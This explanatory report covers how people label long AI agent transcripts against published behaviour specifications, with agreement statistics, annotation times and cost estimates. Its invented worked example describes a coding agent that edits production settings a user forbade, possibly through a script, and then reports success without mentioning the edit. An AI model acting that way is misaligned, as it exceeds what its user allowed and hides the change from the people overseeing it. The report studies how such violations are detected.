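# Human annotation of long AI transcripts against a written behaviour specification

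## What annotators are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Companies that build large language models publish specifications, which are documents setting out how they want those models to behave. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. To find out whether a model followed its specification in a given conversation, people called annotators read the transcript and label which rules the model kept and where it broke any. Researchers have long relied on annotators to label sentences, reviews and short chat replies, but labelling long transcripts is a newer difficulty. A model working as an agent runs commands, edits files and calls other software on a user's behalf, and one request can produce a transcript of hundreds of steps. A step is one recorded event, such as a message, a tool call or the result that a tool returns. Much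 of the evidence on how well people label such transcripts comes from related work, such as finding errors in agent runs, and only some of it comes from labelling against a specification.

### The documents

A specification is long, so a label has to refer to a particular clause, meaning a single rule or principle within it. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe model specifications as long, structured documents that define what a model should and should not do across different stages of an interaction, subject areas and risks. To generate training data from such documents, they break OpenAI's into separate rules and tag each one, for instance as encouraging or forbidding a behaviour. They also rank the rules because some conflict, such as one that favours detailed help and one that forbids medical advice.

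OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records updates to it in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version groups its guidance under five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

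OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the spec's hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from its defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, may shift with hints in the context. So an annotator often cannot label a reply without knowing its context. For example, a string of insults breaks a default against abuse unless the user asked for a roast.

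The October revision lowered the authority of the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which comes up often in agent runs. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle. The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it was previously at root level, the top of the hierarchy, where no instruction in a conversation can override it. He regrets the change, but also reports a Claude Opus model's opinion that it makes no functional difference. Even if that is right, each label should include the date of the version the annotator used, so that others can later tell which rule the agent broke.

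Anthropic published its current constitution on January 22, 2026, and announced it in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In *Claude’s Constitution*, the company calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it wrote the text primarily for Claude, preferring precision to accessibility. OpenAI, by contrast, names humans as the main readers of the Model Spec. thezvi sees rules of action in OpenAI's document and an emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. If that reading is fair, annotating against the constitution probably takes more preparation, because somebody must first turn a passage about character into a yes-or-no question.

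Neither company claims that its models fully follow these documents. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and CNA reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about the October version. How far the models fall short, and on which clauses, is an empirical question.

### Why people still do the labelling

A language model can also serve as an automated judge, reading a clause and a transcript and returning a label far more cheaply than a person does. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one to test 26 models against a code for social behaviour that forbids, among other things, flattery, claims to have a body or a private life, and tricks to prolong the chat. The code is their own, but a developer could use the same procedure. They assembled 969 opening messages, about a third of them unaltered messages from real users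 and the rest rewritten from real ones. For each message they listed the requirements that a reply might break, which gave 3,147 separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6 made the judgements, more than 80,000 across the 26 models.

To test their judge, Huang and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as replacements and found the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. That is good evidence about the ranking but much weaker evidence about the rates, because a judge that is equally too strict with every model would get every rate wrong and leave the ranking intact. Three language models may also well share a blind spot. The researchers therefore also checked their judge against human labels. A specification describes what people at a company want, so the test of a judge's reading is whether informed people reading the same record come to the same answer.

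*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how well papers in natural language processing document their own use of annotators. Twelve people, from master's students to professors, labelled 41 papers containing 72 annotation tasks. At least two of them labelled each paper independently and discussed their differences. A third annotator then decided any remaining disagreements, a process called adjudication, to produce the final reference labels. Six language models did the same task, and their labels were compared with the reference labels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the reference labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human annotators had agreed with each other at 0.585. Based on that result, the researchers used the model to label 1,603 more papers.

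The two figures are not quite comparable, because adjudication has removed from the reference labels some of the errors that remain in a single annotator's labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues separately compared the model against the individual labels, and that comparison also favoured the model. When people agree with each other only moderately, a judge that scores moderately against their labels might be poor, or it might be as good as the labels allow anyone to detect, so the agreement between annotators has to be measured before the judge's score can be interpreted.

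### Reading one transcript

In an invented example, an annotator reads a 200-step transcript in which a user asks a coding agent to repair a service that keeps failing its tests. At step 3 the user tells the agent not to change the production configuration (the live service's settings). At step 140 the agent changes it. At step 200 the tests pass and the agent reports that the work is done.

The annotator's job goes roughly in this order:

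1. **Read the request and the standing instructions.** Standing instructions are those that hold for the whole episode, that is, for the complete run from first message to last. They may come from the developer's system message or, as here, from a remark by the user near the start. An annotator who skims step 3 has already lost the case.

2. **Follow the record.** The annotator tracks what the agent did and also whether the instructions changed. Under OpenAI's rule, as thezvi describes it, a later command overrides an earlier one at the same level of authority. If the user had written at step 90 that the agent could now edit the production settings, step 140 would be fine. To call it a violation, the annotator has to establish that no such message exists anywhere between the two steps.

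3. **Find the passages to which a clause applies.** At least two clauses of the Model Spec bear on step 140. One, which OpenAI added in September 2025, limits an agent to the actions that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The other is the principle on side effects, and because it covers communication as well as control, the annotator must also read on past step 140 to see whether the agent told the user what it had done. The passage may not be an obvious one, either. The October version includes a new note against getting round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so a script that the agent wrote at step 120 and that altered the settings when it ran would count too.

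4. **Decide.** The ban makes this case easy. Without it the annotator would have to fall back on the considerations that OpenAI lists for side effects, such as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective and sparing the user bad surprises, and would have to weigh them against getting the task done quickly. Two careful readers could agree on every event in the run and still differ over what the clause requires.

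5. **Cite the evidence.** Here that means step 3 and step 140, plus any later message in which the agent disclosed or concealed the edit. With the citation, a second reader can check the label without repeating the whole search. It also reveals whether two annotators who both wrote "violated" had the same event in mind.

Viewed by itself, step 140 is a tool call that changes one value in a settings file, perhaps raising a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, followed by confirmation that the file was saved. Coding agents make edits like this all the time. Nothing in the call refers to a ban, and if the file's name does not contain the word "production", the annotator needs another part of the transcript to know what the file is. The step is a violation only because a sentence 137 steps earlier banned the edit and nothing since then has permitted it. A reader who saw only steps 130 to 150 would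 very likely clear the step, and that would be a reasonable judgement given what they had read.

Much existing material does not prepare annotators for long transcripts. Huang and colleagues limited their benchmark to requirements that can be judged from a single response, and left out those about long-term interaction. OpenAI's worked examples inside the Model Spec are short pairs of prompt and response, usually with one compliant and one violating answer, and the company says they are not meant to simulate a full, realistic conversation. They help annotators learn where the boundary of a clause lies, but they give no practice in finding the passages that need judging.

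### Verdicts, checklists and step labels

Annotators can record what they found in several forms, which carry different amounts of information.

An episode verdict is one label for the whole run. In the coding example the label is "violated", and it would be the same if the agent had broken ten clauses forty times. With a clause-by-clause checklist, the annotator answers a separate question about the episode for each clause: did the agent stay within the agreed scope, did it disclose its side effects, was it honest about its results? The coding agent fails the first and passes the second only if it told the user about the edit in good time. A step label applies to one step, so the annotator marks step 140 as a violation and, in a full labelling, marks the other 199 steps as clear.

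A violation rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because the choice of unit changes the rate even when annotators agree on every label. In Huang and colleagues' results, Grok 4.7 violated 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate of any model, but it violated at least one requirement in 32.2% of messages. Both figures come from the same labels. The second is higher because each message has a little over three checks on average, and a message counts as a violation if it fails any of them. The difference is much larger for long transcripts. In the coding run, 0.5% of steps and 100% of episodes contained a violation.

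How much of the episode a label covers also matters. Huang and colleagues built a second set of 229 conversations, two to five turns long, in which the original chatbot's first reply was clean but a later one broke a requirement. An annotator who labelled only the first replies would have cleared all 229. Because the researchers selected the conversations for this pattern, the set cannot show how common late violations are in ordinary use, but it does show that they occur in real conversations after only a few turns.

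### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

There is no answer key for these labels, so the usual check is to have two annotators label the same material independently and compare the results. Agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, since both annotators may have missed the same step in a long transcript. But if two trained annotators label the same transcript differently, at least one label is wrong or the question has no settled answer.

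The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose annotators A and B label every step of a 200-step run. This example is separate from the coding example and has more flags than the single violation there.

| | B flags the step | B clears the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags the step** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **A clears the step** | 6 | 184 | 190 |
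| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 4 + 184 = 188 of the 200 steps, or 94%, but 184 of those are steps that neither annotator flagged. Of the 16 steps that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only four. B also flagged 40% of the steps that A flagged.

Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

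kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own rate of flagging but chose steps at random. A and B each flag 10 steps in 200, or 5%, so by chance they would both flag a given step with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both clear it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Pe is the sum of these, 0.905. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement above chance that the annotators achieved, which is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

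Percent agreement is high here because violations are rare and both annotators clear most steps. Someone who cleared all 200 steps without opening the transcript would agree with A on 190 of them, or 95%, which is more than B achieved by working carefully. Kappa for that pair would be exactly 0. Kappa can also be low when both annotators find the same violation. If one annotator of the coding run marks its single violation at step 140, where the agent makes the edit, and the other marks it at step 139, where the agent announces the edit, percent agreement is 99% but kappa is very slightly below zero, even though their episode verdicts match.

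That last example also shows why some researchers distrust kappa when violations are rare. Kappa depends not only on how well people label but also on prevalence, the share of items that truly contain a violation. If the annotators had the same 12 disagreements in 200 steps, but jointly flagged 94 steps and jointly cleared 94, percent agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.88.

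Kappa can fall when violations become rarer, even if the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose that each annotator catches 80% of true violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, and that their mistakes are independent. If half of all steps are violations, two such annotators will agree on about 82% of steps, with a kappa of 0.63. If only 2% are violations, they will agree on about 96% of steps, but kappa will be 0.35. More than half of each annotator's flags will then be false alarms, because there are so many harmless steps to flag by mistake. The lower kappa reflects this loss of label quality, which percent agreement does not show.

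Readers therefore cannot compare kappas from two sets of transcripts unless they know how common violations were in each. The four counts in the table are more informative than either summary and fit on one line.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. The formula is alpha = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. For the table above, Do is 0.06 and De is about 0.095, so alpha is 0.37, almost the same as kappa. Low prevalence lowers alpha in the same way. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some have not labelled every item, and it can treat a confusion between "minor" and "serious" as a smaller disagreement than one between "none" and "serious". Projects that spread long transcripts over a pool of annotators usually have missing labels, which makes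 alpha more convenient than kappa. Many projects publish neither. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers in natural language processing often omit their agreement values and adjudication procedure, and that studies evaluating models are especially likely to do so.

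## How long labelling takes and what it costs

In the studies that report a time, one reader spends between 8 and 40 minutes on an agent transcript, and checks by other people can triple the total time. These studies involved finding errors in agent runs, which takes similar reading but usually uses a much shorter set of rules. There seems to be no published time for labelling transcripts against a developer's specification.

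### Reported times

For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging mark every error in 148 agent runs. Some runs came from GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web, and the rest from SWE-bench, where an agent fixes bugs in real software. The annotators recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact. They also scored each run overall, including how well the agent followed the user's instructions. Annotation took 30 minutes for a GAIA run and 40 for a SWE-bench run. Four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The annotators did not check facts outside the transcript, such as whether a web page really contained what the agent reported. Deshpande and colleagues note that such checks would add time. An honesty clause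 would often require them.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the claim that a SWE-bench run takes human annotators about two hours. That figure is the sum of five passes, not one person's reading time. *Counsel*'s own annotators, three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each, took about 20 minutes per run on tau-bench and 30 on DA-Code, a set of data-science tasks. Their job was lighter because they only checked errors that a model had already flagged. The tau-bench work is the closest any of these timed studies comes to labelling against a specification, because the agent serves simulated customers of a shop and has to follow the shop's written policy, for instance on cancelling orders.

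In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science were asked to find the earliest decisive error in failed agent runs and the role responsible for it, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reports 8 to 12 minutes for runs in which several agents handle industrial maintenance. Reviewers compared the reasoning, tool call and result at each step, looking for hallucinations (claims or actions that the record does not support).

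*MAADBench* (2026) reports that three experts each labelled all 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When, which took 84.3 person-hours in total. Dividing 84.3 hours by 184 gives 27.5 minutes per run for all three experts together, or about nine minutes each, but the researchers give 27.5 minutes as the time per run for each annotator.

| Study | What the reader did | Length of the record | One reading | All passes |
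|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | Marked every error and scored the run | 8.3 model or tool calls on average | 30 min | about 110 min |
| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | Marked every error and scored the run | 32.6 model or tool calls on average | 40 min | about 120 min |
| Pisupati and colleagues, tau-bench | Checked errors that a model had flagged | Customer-service conversation with tool calls | about 20 min | |
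| Pisupati and colleagues, DA-Code | Checked errors that a model had flagged | Fewer steps than tau-bench, with more text in each | about 30 min | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Found the root error and the role responsible | 156 steps and 182,000 characters on average | 30–40 min | |
| Badave and colleagues | Looked for hallucinations | 4 steps in the printed example | 8–12 min | |
| Who&When, from *MAADBench* | Found the decisive error and the agent responsible | 22 steps on average | about 9 min | 27.5 min |

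Length seems to have little effect on these times, since a reading takes roughly half an hour whether the record has 8 entries or 156. The time per entry therefore varies widely. Annotators in *TRAIL* spent 3.6 minutes per call on GAIA runs and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench runs, while those in *LongRCA Bench* had about 13 seconds per step. These figures are not directly comparable, because the units differ between datasets and looking for one root error is a narrower job than marking every error. Still, the similar totals look more like a time budget than a measure of how long each record needs.

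Annotation time grows with document length when the software prevents skipping. In *LongtoNotes* (Shridhar, Monath and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked which expressions in a long document refer to the same person or thing. Their tool asked a separate question about each group of expressions, so a longer document meant more questions and more possible answers to each one, and annotation time rose. The project took 400 hours for 283 documents averaging 2,615 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Three people annotated a tenth of the material and one person annotated the rest, so each reading averaged a little over an hour, for a text that a person can read in about ten minutes.

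The time needed to label every step of a transcript against a specification would probably grow with the number of steps. At the pace of the SWE-bench annotators in *TRAIL*, labelling a 156-step run would take a little over three hours.

### Whether half an hour is enough to read the record

Zhang and colleagues publish the size of their histories, which allows a rough check of reading time, though they do not do this calculation themselves. The 1,140 histories contain 207.7 million characters, or about 182,000 each. At six characters per word, including the space, the average history has about 30,000 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary prose, would need just over two hours to read it. In 35 minutes they would read 8,400 words, or 28% of the history, with no time left to think or to write down a reason.

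Average reading time varies widely among the five sources of runs. By the same arithmetic, an average run from SWE-bench Pro, which consists of software repairs, would take more than five hours to read, and one from TravelPlanner, which supplies 60% of the collection, would take nearly two hours. An average VitaBench run would take only 16 minutes, but VitaBench runs make up less than a tenth of the collection. The longest SWE-bench Pro history has 1.2 million characters and would take about 14 hours to read.

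The two-hour estimate for reading an average record may be too high, because logs are full of repeated output. If an agent prints the same file four times, a programmer recognizes the later copies at a glance. The estimate may also be too low, since code and error messages are slower to read than prose when the details matter. Annotators typically took 30 to 40 minutes, though some may have spent much longer on the largest runs. Even if half of the average record is repetition that nobody needs to read, the other half would take an hour, which is longer than the typical annotation time.

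So although Zhang and colleagues asked for a review of the complete history, the annotators very likely skimmed and jumped between parts rather than reading every line. This was easier because they had model-written summaries of the activity to navigate by, and knew from the start that the run had failed and what the automatic evaluator had concluded.

Skimming is a reasonable way to look for the cause of a known failure, because the reader can start at the failure and work backwards. But a broken clause may not cause a visible failure. The coding agent in the earlier example finished with its tests passing, so nothing at the end would have led a reader back to the forbidden edit at step 140. When annotators skim, "not violated" is the label most likely to be wrong, because it covers every step, including those the annotator skipped.

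### What a whole project costs

The working time for a project is roughly:

hours = N × [R × (t + k × m) + d × a] / 60 + T

- N is the number of transcripts and R the number of people who read each one.
- t is the time for a first reading, in minutes.
- k is the number of clauses that a reader has to look up, and m the minutes that each look-up takes.
- d is the share of transcripts that go to adjudication, and a the minutes that adjudication takes.
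- T is the time for training and practice, in hours.

If two people read each of 500 transcripts, and each reading takes 35 minutes, the readings take 500 × 2 × 35 = 35,000 minutes, or 583 hours. If the readers disagree on 40% of the transcripts, and each of those takes 20 minutes to adjudicate, adjudication adds 500 × 0.4 × 20 = 4,000 minutes, or 67 hours. The total is 650 hours, and 90% of it is reading. This assumes that the 35 minutes include looking up clauses, and it excludes training.

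| Change to the example | Total hours |
|---|---|
| None | 650 |
| The adjudicator needs 35 minutes instead of 20 | 700 |
| Every transcript goes to adjudication | 750 |
| Three people read each transcript | 942 |
| Each reading takes two hours | 2,067 |

Cutting five minutes from each reading would save 83 hours, more than the team would save by dropping adjudication. A manager with a fixed budget therefore has a strong reason to shorten the readings, and nobody could tell from the labels afterwards that they had done so.

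A team can also save time by giving only some transcripts a second reader. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,343 usable readings of 1,041 transcripts in their main phase, or about 1.3 each. Pisupati and colleagues used three annotators for an initial batch of 15 runs and then one annotator per run. With 1.3 readers per transcript, the reading time in the example falls to about 380 hours, but the team can measure agreement only on the transcripts that two people read.

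Adjudication takes a larger share of the time when texts are short. For *CEI* (2026), a test of how well models grasp implied meaning, students labelled 300 short scenarios at about a minute each, with three students per scenario. Labelling therefore took about 15 hours, and adjudication took another 8, about a third of the total. A team that budgets for long transcripts in the same proportions will leave too little time for reading.

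Training time is harder to estimate. Shridhar and colleagues held several hour-long sessions and ran a pilot on about 5% of their documents. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators practise on 100 transcripts. Judging by the number of label pairs they report, each transcript was read about three times. At 35 minutes a reading, that is about 175 hours of practice, compared with about 780 hours for the main phase. If a specification project needs practice in the same proportion, that adds about 130 hours to the example.

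Published totals suggest that 650 hours is a realistic order of magnitude. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of automated judges for agents that operate a computer, had three people label every run. The labelling, a review of the disagreements and a second check of the hardest cases took roughly 800 hours in total. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes manual annotation alone as "prohibitively expensive" for its 1,794 runs by coding agents, which had about 35 steps each. Reading each run twice, at 40 minutes per reading, would have taken about 2,400 hours. Instead, a model drafted the labels and two people checked them.

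Estimates can also be badly wrong. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account, supplied by the vendor that did the work, of the time spent on 850 recordings of people carrying out long computer tasks. The work was estimated at 1,960 hours but took 6,077.5, because calibration led to extra rounds of review. Annotation took 4 of the 7.15 hours per recording, but that included inventing and performing the tasks, so it is a poor guide to labelling time. The reviews are more comparable, and their 3.15 hours per recording add up to more than the original estimate for the whole project.

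### More clauses

The 650-hour estimate doesn't include extra time for looking up clauses. That may be fair for a handful of rules that the annotators know by heart, but not for a whole specification. In the example, every clause that takes each reader one extra minute per transcript adds 500 × 2 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Ten such clauses add 167 hours, and fifty add 833, which is more time than the reading takes.

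The one-minute figure is a guess, and the real time depends on the clause. A reader can decide whether the agent used insulting language while reading the transcript. To decide whether it stayed within the agreed scope, the reader has to collect all the instructions and compare them with all the actions. Readers also cannot keep fifty clauses in mind at once. If a team has them read the transcript five times, checking ten clauses on each pass, the largest term in the formula is multiplied by five. Five passes at 35 minutes each would take 2,917 hours.

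Adjudication time also grows with the number of clauses, since each clause is another chance to disagree. If two readers disagree on each clause 5% of the time, independently of the other clauses, they will disagree somewhere in 40% of transcripts with 10 clauses and in 92% with 50. At 20 minutes per disputed transcript, adjudication would rise from 67 hours to 154. Each disputed transcript would also take longer than 20 minutes, because the average transcript would have 2.5 conflicts to settle instead of 0.5. Real disagreements probably cluster in difficult transcripts, which would make the 92% too high without changing the average number of conflicts.

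The cheapest remedy is to decide in advance which clauses can apply. Huang and colleagues did this for each message in their test of social behaviour. A team labelling agent transcripts could do it once per task instead of once per transcript. *MAADBench* describes a dataset where an expert defined the expected course of a run once for each of 637 prompts, and software then applied the labels to all 5,169 runs, about eight per prompt. A list of applicable clauses would transfer less reliably from one run to another, because an agent can do something that nobody foresaw when drawing up the list. The coding agent's user, for example, might not have asked for anything that involved production settings.

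### Hourly rates

Hourly pay for this kind of work varies by a factor of ten or more. At the low end, *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating users, paid its ten trained annotators 50 yuan, or about $7. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) paid two annotators in Beijing with experience in AI safety between $8.53 and $9.18 to check agent test scenarios. Shridhar and colleagues paid about $15, as did *CommunityBench* (2026), whose three annotators compared model responses against a written profile of an online community and were told to judge by that profile alone. That task is similar to applying a specification, although the responses were not long transcripts.

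Professionals cost much more. Mercor is a company that recruits people to grade and train AI models. Its advertisement *Business Domain Expert* offers $60 to $80 an hour to experts who complete one task and then rank five model attempts at it. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, which invites doctors, lawyers and analysts, among others, offers $50 to $140. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's website claims an average of $86. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average US pay for AI trainers at $31 in early 2026, based on job listings. These figures come from Mercor, which has an interest in making the work look well paid, and they exclude whatever it charges clients on top.

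At $15 an hour, the 650-hour example costs about $9,750, or $20 per transcript. At Mercor's claimed average of $86 an hour, it costs $55,900, or $112 per transcript, and the total would rise to about $178,000 if each reading took two hours. *MAADBench* estimates that a *TRAIL* run costs $38 to label, assuming a rate of $20 an hour. At $86 an hour, the same 115 minutes would cost $165.

Not every transcript needs a professional, however. A chat about drug doses may need a pharmacist, but someone without a relevant degree can see that an agent ignored a plain instruction. If 100 of the 500 transcripts go to readers at $86 an hour and the other 400 to readers at $15, the same 650 hours cost about $19,000. The saving depends on sorting the transcripts correctly before anyone has read them.

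## Agreement between annotators as transcripts grow longer

Adding a second annotator nearly doubles the cost of labelling a transcript, and the main benefit is a measure of agreement. Two trained annotators often disagree on long agent runs, though how often depends heavily on what they have to decide. The effect of length itself is harder to determine, because long runs also tend to differ from short ones in other ways.

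### Finding where a run went wrong

*LongRCA Bench* gives the most detailed figures. Zhang and colleagues had graduate students trace failed runs, which averaged 156 steps, to the root step and the role responsible. A role is one member of the team of agents and tools that produced the run, such as the planner or the agent that searches for accommodation. The annotators worked independently and wrote a reason that cited the record of the run.

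The root step is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which contributed to the failure and which nobody corrected before the end. Later steps that only pass the error along do not count. If one agent carries out another's faulty instruction, the root step is the instruction, but if it departs from a sound instruction, the root step is the departure.

One of the runs, 223 steps long, illustrates what this requires of a reader. A user wants a three-day trip for one person on a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent records five properties and mistakes each nightly price for the two-night total. At step 86, the planner allocates the money that seems to be left. A checking agent approves the budget, and near the end the manager fixes an unrelated arithmetic error but keeps the wrong lodging price. With the right price, flights and lodging alone come to $1,230.

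The reference label is step 73, where the misreading first appears, although the property the team finally chose is noted at step 74. An annotator who picked step 74 would have understood the failure but would still count as disagreeing about the exact step. An annotator who blamed the checking agent would be more than ten steps away and would have a different account of what went wrong.

In the main phase most runs had one annotator, but 286 had two and eight had three, which gives 310 pairs of labels on 294 runs. The table compares these pairs with 296 pairs from the 100 practice runs. The last two columns divide the main-phase pairs by whether both annotators named the same role.

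| | Practice runs | Main phase | Same role | Different role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 296 | 310 | 205 | 105 |
| Same role | 53.7% | 66.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 37.8% | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 46.6% | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
| Median gap in steps | 17.5 | 5 | 0 | 42 |

Few disagreements about the step were near misses, such as step 73 against step 74. Of the 185 pairs of annotators who disagreed, 31 chose steps within five of each other, while 118 chose steps more than 20 apart. Annotators who blamed the same role usually chose the same step. Those who blamed different roles were typically 42 steps apart, so they had probably identified different errors or traced the same error to different origins.

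Chance explains part of the gap between 66.1% agreement on roles and 40.3% on steps. A run has only a few roles, and some are responsible far more often than others. If two annotators guessed at random, in proportion to how often each role is responsible in each of the five sources of runs, they would agree about 30% of the time. (This estimate uses the final labels for the whole collection, because the mix of sources among the 294 runs is not published.) Correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.5 for roles. For steps, chance agreement is almost zero, so the corrected figure stays at about 0.4.

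The 40.3% also puts a rough ceiling on the accuracy of a single annotator. If every run has one correct root step, two annotators who both find it must agree, so both were right in at most 40.3% of cases. If they were equally accurate and made their errors independently, each was right at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. The ceiling on their average accuracy is lower if some runs are easier than others. The published labels should be more accurate than one annotator's, because two experts reviewed the disagreements and every run went through a final check.

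Agreement was markedly higher in the main phase than in the practice runs, although the annotators and the definition of the root step stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues used the practice runs to refine how annotators navigated long histories, traced candidate errors and recorded evidence. That suggests some of the early disagreement came from poor searching. But the two phases used different runs, and the annotators had more practice by the main phase, so it is unclear how much the refined procedure contributed.

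All these labels concern the origin of a failure rather than a violation of a specification, so the 40.3% figure should not be used to forecast agreement in specification work. The annotators in *LongRCA Bench* knew that every run had failed and that they had to name one step, whereas a reader checking a run against a clause may find no violations or twenty. A violation is also usually easier to place. In the invented coding run, the violation is the edit at step 140, even if the agent first planned it at step 90. Readers who notice the same violation would therefore probably agree on its location more often than the students agreed on a root step, but more readers might miss the violation entirely.

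Zhang and colleagues break down the accuracy of six automated methods by run length, but not the agreement between human annotators. All six methods do worse in every longer group of runs than in the shortest group, which covers runs of 10 to 63 steps. When a model reads the whole log in a single prompt, it finds the exact root step in 21.4% of the shortest runs and 1.9% of the longest. The best method's accuracy falls from 34.8% in the shortest group to 18.5% in the next, but rises to 23.6% in the longest.

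These curves are a poor substitute for the missing human figures because the methods are scored against human labels. If annotators are less reliable on long runs, the labels there contain more mistakes, and a model will score worse on them even if it reads long runs just as well as short ones. The mix of tasks also changes from one length group to the next, so Zhang and colleagues decline to treat the pattern as an effect of length.

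### Judging whether the task was completed

Annotators agree much more often when the question is coarse. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, in runs averaging about 60 steps. Ten annotators, all graduate students in AI, marked each item of a task's checklist as passed or failed, and a run counted as complete only if it passed every item. For three of the agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs.

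| Agent | Agreement on completion | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

Hu and colleagues also compared human judgements with those of an automated judge, and after rounding, that comparison gives the same figures for the two agents in the first two rows. This may be a coincidence, or the same data may have gone into both comparisons. If the data were the same, only the OpenCUA row measures agreement between two people. In that row, 98.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.86 implies that the annotators judged only about one run in twenty complete, so the kappa depends on a small number of passes.

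Even with these doubts, a large gap between this result and the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench* is unsurprising. The completion question has two possible answers instead of 156, and the annotators had a checklist. Much of the evidence also appears at the end of the run. Hu and colleagues labelled when each error first became evident. Among the failures where the error became evident within the run, 60% showed no sign of it until the final step. The median delay after the original mistake was 17 steps. A reader who checks the final state carefully can therefore often tell that the task is incomplete without knowing where the agent went wrong.

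Hu and colleagues also had annotators mark the root step, but they do not report how often the annotators agreed on it, so agreement on the two questions cannot be compared on the same runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, the same students read the same runs for both questions, and they agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs and on the step in 40.3%. Length cannot explain that difference, because it was the same for both questions.

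Clauses of a specification probably differ in the same way. An annotator needs only the closing message and the test output to judge whether that message described the test results honestly, but has to read the whole run to apply a clause about agreed scope. An average over all clauses would hide this difference, so a project should report agreement for each clause separately.

### Studies that compare shorter and longer texts

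Work on machine translation offers direct but limited evidence that agreement falls with length. In *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality*, Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues (2020) had professional translators mark errors in translations between English and German, with two translators for each direction. They labelled the translations of 200 source segments, marking the affected words and choosing from 13 error types. Kappa for the error type assigned to each word was 0.33 from German into English and 0.40 from English into German.

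In a footnote, Elbayad and colleagues say that agreement drops in longer segments and speculate that these are harder to annotate, but they give no figures. They saw the drop even though their sample excluded the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of the source sentences. The remaining sentences were of fairly ordinary length, far shorter than an agent run.

One possible reason is that the translators labelled long segments less completely, in which case two of them could easily leave out different errors. The number of errors they marked per word generally rose with the length of the source sentence, as did the difficulty of the sentences by automatic measures. But they marked the most mistranslations per word in fairly short segments, and fewer as segments grew longer. Elbayad and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to label every error in a short segment than in a long one.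 They also suggest that short segments contain fewer fluency problems, which makes it clearer which words are mistranslated.

In *LongtoNotes*, annotators linked expressions for the same person or thing in documents that are sometimes closer in length to an agent run. Shridhar and colleagues report that longer documents generally had more disagreements, but that the number stayed manageably small. Broadcast conversations, which average 4,071 tokens, had more disagreements than telephone conversations, which average 2,157.

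These figures are counts, however, and annotators have more questions to disagree about in a longer document. Across the whole project, pairs of annotators gave the same answer to about 90% of questions. At that rate, a pair would disagree on average twice in a document with 20 questions and ten times in one with 100. The count could therefore rise even if annotators were just as reliable on long documents as on short ones.

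The 90% agreement is notable because some pairs of linked expressions were thousands of words apart. But the annotators did not have to find the questions, because the software presented each one in turn. They also started from groups of expressions that earlier annotators had marked within each part of the document. A reader who checks an agent run for violations gets no such list. The result suggests that annotators can reach high agreement on long documents when somebody has already identified the points to be decided, but it is little evidence of how often two people would identify the same points on their own.

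### Other differences between short and long runs

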